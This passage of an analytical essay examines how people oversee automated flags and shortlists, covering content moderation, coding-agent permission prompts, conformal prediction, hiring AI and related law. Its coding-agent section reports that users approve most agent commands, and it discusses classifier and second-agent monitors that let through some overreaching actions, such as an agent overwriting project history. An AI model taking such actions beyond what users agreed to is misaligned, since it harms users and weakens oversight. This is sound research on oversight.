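Psychologists first studied this effect, called the *prevalence effect*, in visual search tasks, such as looking for a knife in X-rays of luggage at an airport. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to answer "nothing there".

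Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

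The same thing happened with judgments closer to moderation. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the harmless ones.

When violations are rare, feedback seems to affect whether people miss more of them or object to more content. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while those who got no feedback became more willing to report it. A moderator whose employer checks a sample of her decisions days later is somewhere in between, so it is hard to predict which way her judgments would shift.

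Suppose a queue holds 1,000 posts, of which 300 break the rules. The platform lowers its threshold to catch more violations, and the queue grows to 3,000 posts with 400 violations, so the share of violations falls from 30% to 13%. The restaurant comment and its 60% score are unchanged, but it now sits among many more harmless posts. A moderator without feedback might find it more alarming than before, while one who hears promptly about each mistake might be more inclined to let it go.

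The mix of content differs at least this much between real queues. Facebook removed or restricted content after about 19% of the 654,000 notices of illegal content that EU users sent in the first half of 2025. It removed content after 317 of the 401 notices (79%) from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations that national regulators have approved. The 401 notices exclude another 339 that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal.

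Nobody in these experiments was a working moderator, and clear written rules may keep people's standards more stable than a vague word like "threatening" does. But if a filter does shift moderators' standards, the next filter could reproduce that shift, because platforms train classifiers on reviewers' decisions.

### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Software developers now face a similar queue when they use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code. Before running a command that could do damage, an agent traditionally asks the user to approve or refuse it. The prompt works like a flag, because the software's rules pick out the command for a person's attention without indicating how dangerous it is.

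Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code nearly always approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the approval rate as 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives it as 97%. As with the 95% figure for VioGén, these rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

Anthropic therefore tested people on commands they should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

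Fatigue would explain that decline, and so would the prevalence effect, because each tester saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. The study was also a company's test of its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so for this kind of obvious danger, the human check would have added about half a percentage point.

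Unlike content moderators, users could also decide which commands the agent should ask about. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run nearly any program.

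Both companies responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many customers. A classifier now checks risky actions, and the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's "Auto-review" gives the decision to a second AI agent. In the company's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user before Auto-review. The second agent approves 713 and refuses seven. The coding agent finds safer alternatives to four of the refused actions, and the user hears about the other three.

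The replacement also makes mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier had two stages, a quick yes-or-no check and then a slower check of whatever the first had flagged. The second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic warned that someone who had been carefully checking every command might be worse off with the classifier, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

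In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant from her messages.

That may be why people answer differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task before starting. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some users probably just want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. But they can judge whether a plan matches what they wanted better than they can judge whether the fifty-first command is safe.

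## Does choosing from a shortlist leave the choice with the person?

A person choosing from a shortlist picks from several options, and the system doesn't name a winner, whereas the user of a coding agent that asks for permission can only approve or refuse. But the system has already discarded every other option, and because it can do this in so many ways, a shortlist can steer a decision much further than a flag can. How much of the choice stays with the person depends largely on whether they may go outside the list and whether they can find out what is missing from it.

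### A list with a known error rate

The simplest shortlist always shows a model's top three answers, which is more than an easy case needs but may be too few for a hard one. In *conformal prediction*, a more principled method, the designer decides how often the list should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and uses past cases to work out how long each list has to be.

Suppose a program gives a probability to each of five possible causes of a rash, and a clinic has records of 19 past patients with confirmed diagnoses. For each patient, the designer looks up the probability that the program gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be right. The three lowest are 4%, 12% and 15%. For a 90% list, she takes the second lowest, 12%, as the cut-off. The program then lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 12%. (The numbers are invented.)

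| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 90% | 40% |
| Psoriasis | 5% | 31% |
| Ringworm | 3% | 17% |
| Scabies | 1% | 8% |
| Lupus | 1% | 4% |
| Shortlist | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |

Ranking a new patient with the 19, by the probability the program gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, shows why the second lowest is the right choice. If the new patient is like the others, she is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places. The list leaves out her diagnosis only if she is in one of the bottom two, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%.

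In general, the designer gives each past case a score of 1 minus the probability of the right answer. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here that is the 18th of 19 scores, which belongs to the patient with 12%.

This works even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces longer lists, but they still contain the right answer 90% of the time. But the method requires new patients to resemble the old ones, so the guarantee no longer holds if a clinic starts seeing a different population.

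The guarantee also holds only on average. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 97% of 800 patients with ordinary rashes but only 62% of 200 patients with unusual ones, it includes the right diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 overall, which meets the advertised 90%. A doctor who trusts that figure when seeing an unusual rash therefore overestimates the chance that the right diagnosis is on the list. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) works out the best way to act on such lists by assuming that the guarantee holds for every kind of case, but calls this an idealisation.

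Patient B's doctor can't see that the program rated eczema more than twice as likely as ringworm. If she knows that the patient has just bought a kitten, which makes ringworm more likely, she can't combine that fact with the program's estimates. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a list is "underdefined". Patient A's list has only one item, so if the doctor has to choose from the list, the program has made the diagnosis.

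### Do people do better if they can't leave the list?

Lists of this kind help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object they had seen for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some always saw a model's top three answers, and some saw conformal lists. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and people could choose an answer that wasn't listed.

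In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with the top three. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59% of the time with conformal lists and 55% with the top three. But conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer, which left people the least to decide. The model's first choice was right 67% of the time on the emotion task, so people with lists would have been right more often if they had copied it.

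People chose from the conformal lists between 92% and 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was almost exactly how often the researchers had told them the lists would be right. As with override rates, people can leave a list about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, so this match doesn't show that their trust was well judged. The object task gives some reason to suspect that people left the lists in the wrong cases. The model was bad at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with its lists tended to do worse on these than people without help, though they were free to ignore the lists.

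In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people can't ignore the shortlist. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "oven" or "bear". People alone were right 76% of the time, and the model about 85%. In the strict version, people had to choose from a shortlist made by conformal prediction. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any category.

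People were more accurate in the strict version at every cut-off that gave reasonably good results.

Requiring people to choose from the shortlist can lead to more right answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, and people with a free choice pick an answer outside the list in eight. In six of those eight cases the right answer is on the list, so they are certain to be wrong. In the other two it isn't, and they get one right. If they had to choose from the list, they might get four of the first six right and neither of the other two, which makes four right answers instead of one.

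Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give a similar explanation. In the lenient version, people got a case wrong when the list included the right answer more often than they found the right answer when the list lacked it. But those errors seem to include wrong picks from the list, which people could also make in the strict version, so the count overstates the harm from choosing outside the list.

A newer experiment extends the idea from single answers to a series of actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI rated each burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares rated within a set distance of the best one. The researchers varied this distance. At 0, the AI in effect made every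 move, and at 1, players could choose any burning square.

Players did best when the distance was about 0.1, which is much nearer to full control by the AI than to free choice. They did about 30% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. Straitouri and colleagues picked the best distance after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the small margin over the AI. If the margin is real, the players' choices among good moves helped, although most of the improvement came from removing bad ones.

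### What a forced choice does to judgment

If people do better when they can't choose an answer outside the list, the list's benefit doesn't come from preserving their judgment. In the photograph task, people had to judge whether the answer was on the list and, if so, which item it was. They were poor enough at the first judgment that the researchers improved the results by requiring them to choose from the list. People still judged which item was correct, except when the list had only one.

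A forced shortlist rules out meaningful judgment, because the person can't choose anything outside it. An employer or hospital may still prefer one, since fewer mistakes are a good reason to limit anyone's freedom. But it can't present the person as a safeguard against the list's omissions. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, doctors aren't allowed to give the right diagnosis to the other 10%.

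Some of those doctors would have been right without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, treat this as a separate kind of harm. They give designers a way to limit how often it happens. The method needs only answers that people gave without help and an assumption that nobody can fully verify. But a system that causes less of this harm may also be less accurate overall.

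Neither experiment on forced choice used experts who had information the model lacked. Participants looking at a distorted photograph know little that the model doesn't, so they have few good reasons to reject its list. A doctor who has examined the patient has more reasons, and might be right more often when she rejects the list. Justifying a rule that doctors must choose from the list would require a test with doctors.

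### When the AI favours one race

Hiring shortlists have no guarantee like the one for conformal lists, so nobody can say that a recruiter's list contains the best candidate 90% of the time. The designer needs past cases with known right answers to set the cut-off, but an employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Several applicants may also be equally good, so there may be no single right answer.

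*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from the University of Washington, tested how closely people follow hiring recommendations that favour one race. The 528 participants screened applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining round the participant had rejected one of the four qualified men.

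Participants did the first round without AI. In the others they saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, that were unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on racial preferences they had measured in three real language models, and also tested its mirror image. With severe bias, the AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. These are the estimates for high-status jobs:

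| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people chose both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it about 90% of the time. Results for low-status jobs were broadly similar.

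Doubting the AI's recommendations gave people only limited protection from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, even people who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white men. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those in workplace bias training, before screening candidates. They chose against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result is also about which groups people preferred for which jobs, so it doesn't show that the test made them follow the AI less.

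The four candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so participants who used the AI to break the tie never chose a worse person for the job. People might resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. But real applicants are often hard to separate, and an employer who checked any one of these decisions would find three qualified men on the list and would have to look across many decisions to see the bias.

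The AI marked the candidates it recommended, but participants could also see the other résumés. They still mostly left out someone it hadn't recommended. A recruiter who receives only the recommended résumés can't compare them with the rest.

### Recruiters have always narrowed the field

Defenders of AI shortlists can reply that no recruiter reads everything. In one of two experiments in *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), 34,493 people applied for a single junior programming job. The researchers write that recruiters with thousands of applications can't avoid using some rule of thumb. That rule may well be a bad one. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

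AI can also improve a shortlist. In their other experiment, Aka and colleagues took 1,108 applicants who had completed an interview with an AI and randomly decided whether a recruiter would see the AI's report on each one. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the recruiters' shortlists without knowing whether the recruiter had seen a report. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The gap is only just statistically significant, and two of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the AI interviewer.

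The recruiters in this experiment still chose the shortlist, and the AI gave them more information without reducing the number of candidates. They could have checked the AI's ratings against the interview video and transcript, but recruiters on the platform typically don't. The pass rates cover only people who made a shortlist, so they don't show how many good applicants each method left out. About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never finished it, and a recruiter who considers only those who finished excludes the rest without judging them.

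The defenders are right that an AI shortlist doesn't replace a careful reading of every application, and it may well be better than the recruiter's own rule. The stronger objection is to many employers using the same rule.

Suppose each of five employers rejects 60% of applicants. If their recruiters decide independently, about 8% of the people who apply to all five will be rejected by all five. One recruiter's odd preferences do less damage when the others don't share them. If the employers instead use the same program, and it judges each applicant the same way every time, 60% will be rejected by all five.

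Real employers fall somewhere in between. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one vendor. Significantly more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be predicted if decisions were independent. The same prediction had been accurate in other hiring data, from employers without a shared vendor. The researchers also reran the algorithms to work out how each applicant would have done at every other position, and found that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them.

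The study also found racial disparities that individual recruiters were unlikely to notice. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where their group's disadvantage was large enough to count as "adverse impact" under US employment standards. Earlier research had found little disparity because it pooled all of a vendor's positions, which averaged out the disparities at individual positions.

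Some screening programs are inconsistent. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. An applicant near the cut-off might make the shortlist on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the recruiter would have no way to tell that this had happened.

### Getting back someone the list left out

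A doctor who disagrees with a list of three diagnoses can think of a fourth, because she knows what other diseases exist and can still examine the patient. A recruiter usually doesn't know who else applied, so to consider someone left off the shortlist, she needs access to the full pool and some way to search it.

Access to the rejected applications does little good by itself. Suppose 400 people apply, 20 of them are excellent, and the AI's shortlist of 20 includes 12 of those. The other eight are among the 380 rejected applicants. If the recruiter opens 20 rejected applications at random, she will find an average of 0.4 excellent candidates, and will probably conclude that the AI missed nobody. But if she knows that the job needs someone who has run a night shift, and the AI ignored this, she can use that knowledge to search the rejected applications. A search for "night shift" might bring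 up 15 people, including four of the eight.

Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job site, first see a list of candidates recommended by an AI. They can skip this list, and can then run their own searches with keywords and filters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs for which the recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates, or about 23 per job. In what appears to be a summary of the same study, the research group NERDS reports that recruiters' own lists were fairer to men and women than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who worked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people.

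Recruiters chose whether to use the suggestions, so those who combined both methods may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison also covers gender balance, not the quality of the candidates. Still, it is some evidence that seeing an AI's list first doesn't stop people from looking beyond it, at least when searching is an ordinary part of their job.

A system can also add candidates without removing any. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* describes an experiment in which an online labour market suggested workers whom employers could invite to apply. Employers with technical jobs who got suggestions filled 20% more of their openings, and there was no evidence that they hired fewer of the workers the system hadn't recommended. Bad suggestions would have wasted these employers' time, but they could still have chosen anyone who had applied.

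## Who is held responsible when a person acts on a flag?

The person who acts on a flag or picks from a shortlist usually signs the decision, and so seems responsible for it. Companies and public agencies can use that signature to avoid rules that would apply if a machine had decided. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out whether an output is advice or already the decision. Some have looked at the form of the output, and others at how people use it.

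### The FDA's preference for lists

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Programs that analyse medical images never qualify, which is why stroke triage software is still a device. A program that works from a patient's records may qualify, and its developer can then sell it without FDA review.

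In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, published in September 2022, the FDA accepted a list of treatment options as a recommendation, even one in order of priority. It did not accept a single answer, which it thought directed the doctor instead of supporting her. The agency based this on automation bias, arguing that without a list "the user is more likely to accept a single output as correct".

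Risk scores also failed the test. The FDA treated a score for a particular disease as "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output", although a score doesn't specify an action. According to MedTech Dive, this brought tools that predict sepsis or stroke under the agency's oversight for the first time. The physician in the trauma study who wanted to know whether "medium risk" meant "recommended" might have agreed with the FDA that there is little difference between a score and a recommendation.

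Critics said that the agency had gone beyond the law. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, argued that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, since all such software involves automation. It also argued that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most probable. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), published on the physicians' site KevinMD, made the same point: "Clinicians do not think in artificially padded lists."

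The FDA also had little evidence for its concern. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, notes that the agency cited only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. Newer experiments don't clearly favour lists either. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw up to three candidate answers corrected fewer of the AI's errors than raters who had no help.

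Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wrote in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that many makers of medical record software had deliberately limited its features to avoid regulation. If so, some medical software gives coarse outputs because its makers wanted to avoid a review, not because anyone thought doctors would judge better with less information.

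### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued the current text on January 29. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. It also dropped the sentence about risk scores. Developers no longer need FDA review to sell a program that predicts future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. A program that uses the same facts to predict heart trouble in the next 24 hours is still a regulated device, because the doctor has less time to check it.

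The warning about automation bias is still there, but the FDA removed the comparison between a single output and a list.

The FDA could reverse this change. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that single outputs still fail the legal test and the FDA has only chosen not to act. They also question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients, and they note that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first.

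It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't specify how the FDA will judge this. One of the agency's examples is a program that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Someone has to set the threshold for "highly improbable", and a doctor who sees only one diagnosis can't tell whether the program gave the next one a 1% chance or a 15% chance.

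Medical researchers had broader worries. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* warns that wider use of such software could increase automation bias and the loss of clinical skill. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They call for studies of whether software should show doctors a long list of possible diagnoses or only the top few, a question the 2022 guidance had treated as settled.

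The FDA may be moving away from assessing devices by the form of their output. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), under the paper's approach the agency would assess a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

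### When producing a score is already a decision

European courts have paid more attention to what happens after a system produces its output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

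SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency described its methods in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low.

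The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it receives only the score and generally doesn't know how it was made. The Court therefore placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has that information.

A weakness of the test is that a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the bank is copying the score, as with the 95% figure for Spain's police. The Court also gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong enough. But the Court's purpose was to protect applicants, and an applicant with a low score needs an explanation whether or not the bank copied it.

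In February 2025 the CJEU decided a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, but not to the algorithm itself.

That September, Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling to KSV1870, another credit agency. An energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of the agency's score, with no human involved. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority banned KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent. But it accepted the supplier's automated rejection as necessary for entering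 into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for explaining too little. KSV1870 couldn't use the same exception because it had no contract with the customer.

### Three bands for job seekers

A second Austrian case had the opposite outcome. The country's employment service developed AMAS, a program that used facts such as age, gender, education and health to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. It then put each person in a high, medium or low band. People in the low band could get most kinds of support but not expensive specialised training.

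The data protection authority banned the program in 2020. According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010*, 2023), the authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it argued that they didn't bind the employment service, and that some decisions might still rest on the profile alone.

On September 1, 2025, a lower court ruled that AMAS was lawful. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's reasons. Advisers interviewed every job seeker before settling on a band, could see an explanation of the program's result, and were allowed or even obliged to depart from it. The program couldn't overwrite their corrections. Offices tracked those corrections so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the program's band.

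The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a program's recommendations. The court found no sign of this, given the instructions and controls. This is good evidence that advisers had information of their own and the freedom to use it. The court's reported reasons don't cover how often advisers changed a band, or whether they changed the bands that were wrong. An adviser could follow every instruction, hold every interview and still agree with every band the program assigned. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

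### "Preparatory" tasks and "meaningful" involvement

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers can avoid those duties if their system poses little risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that somebody else makes.

The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks is narrow, and it may not cover a shortlist even though a recruiter still chooses. The Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives examples such as indexing files and translating documents. The European Commission's *Article 6* adds that a system on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. A program that scores job applicants or defendants from their personal data would therefore usually be high-risk, even if it only produces a number. According to Freshfields,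 draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 exempt only components that are genuinely separate and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

High-risk systems must then meet Article 14, on human oversight. Developers have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in practice, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model may not get the technical information it needs to show that it complies, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

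Article 14 covers the first two parts of meaningful judgment fairly well, because it deals with what the overseer can see and whether she is free to disagree. It doesn't itself require anyone to show that overseers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. Knowing about automation bias offers only modest protection, since participants in the NASA experiment knew their aid could fail and followed its wrong directives anyway.

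None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Britain's data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

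The test rules out a person who just clicks "confirm". It is harder to apply to a fraud investigator who spends five minutes on each flagged file, closes few of them and never looks at an unflagged one. She is involved in the files she opens, but the program alone has decided who won't be investigated. Organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person decided, because the same Act also made solely automated decisions easier to use lawfully, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

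### New York's "simplified output"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

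The city's rules then narrowed the law. An output substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore applies if an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight, and experience and an interview 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, though the employer might hire many of the same people.

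The documented weight of an AI recommendation may also differ from the weight recruiters actually give it. The people who followed a severely biased AI in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues might have sincerely said that its recommendation was only one factor in their decisions.

An employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reported that investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may have concluded that its tool wasn't covered.

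Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An applicant who doesn't know that a program made a shortlist can hardly complain about it, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most problems.

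### Do warnings help a judge?

Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to keep responsibility with the judge by adding warnings to risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't check how the tool had weighed the facts about him.

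The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must justify the sentence with reasons independent of the scores. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high.

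The Wisconsin court and the CJEU both asked whether a score determined the outcome. The CJEU relied on a finding about what banks do when they see a low score, while the Wisconsin court relied on instructions to the judge and the reasons the judge gives. But a judge can sincerely give independent reasons for a sentence that the score influenced.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings by asking 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in 50 past cases, where the researchers knew who had gone on to reoffend. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but didn't change whether they granted bail or make them better at picking out the defendants who reoffended. Using plainer language or telling people how inaccurate the tool was made no real difference.

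Only a much stronger version, which combined feedback, payment for correct answers and striking graphical warnings, made participants follow the tool less. By the standard of meaningful judgment, this was worse than no effect, because they mainly stopped following the tool when its advice was closer to the truth.

The participants weren't judges, and bail decisions differ from sentencing. A trained judge might make better use of the warnings, but she would read the same text in every file, and experience with medication alerts suggests she would soon stop noticing it.

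### How jurors treat a missed flag

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked over 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants were told about an AI that had analysed the same scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

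| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, plus how often it misses | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, plus how often its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had flagged the problem, jurors were clearly harsher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they were only slightly more lenient, and the difference could be chance.

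A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to accept flags, even if she is free in principle to dismiss them. If she dismisses one and is wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her. If she accepts a false one, the patient gets an unnecessary test and probably doesn't sue. Albright describes a similar incentive, arguing that judges in Kentucky followed a recommendation partly to share the blame.

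Telling jurors the error rate removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, where support for the patient fell from 73% to 49%. In the lung cancer case, support fell only from 79% to 73%, which could be chance. The error rate matters because jurors hear about a single flag, and only because it turned out to be right. They don't hear about the many false flags that the radiologist correctly dismissed that month. Jurors can judge how common false flags are from the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct.

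Participants in the study read a short description online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. A skilled lawyer would probably bring up the software's error rate anyway. But hospitals that buy flagging software could record how often its flags are wrong on their own patients, which would give a doctor's defence better evidence than the developer's marketing material.

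### The person in the crumple zone

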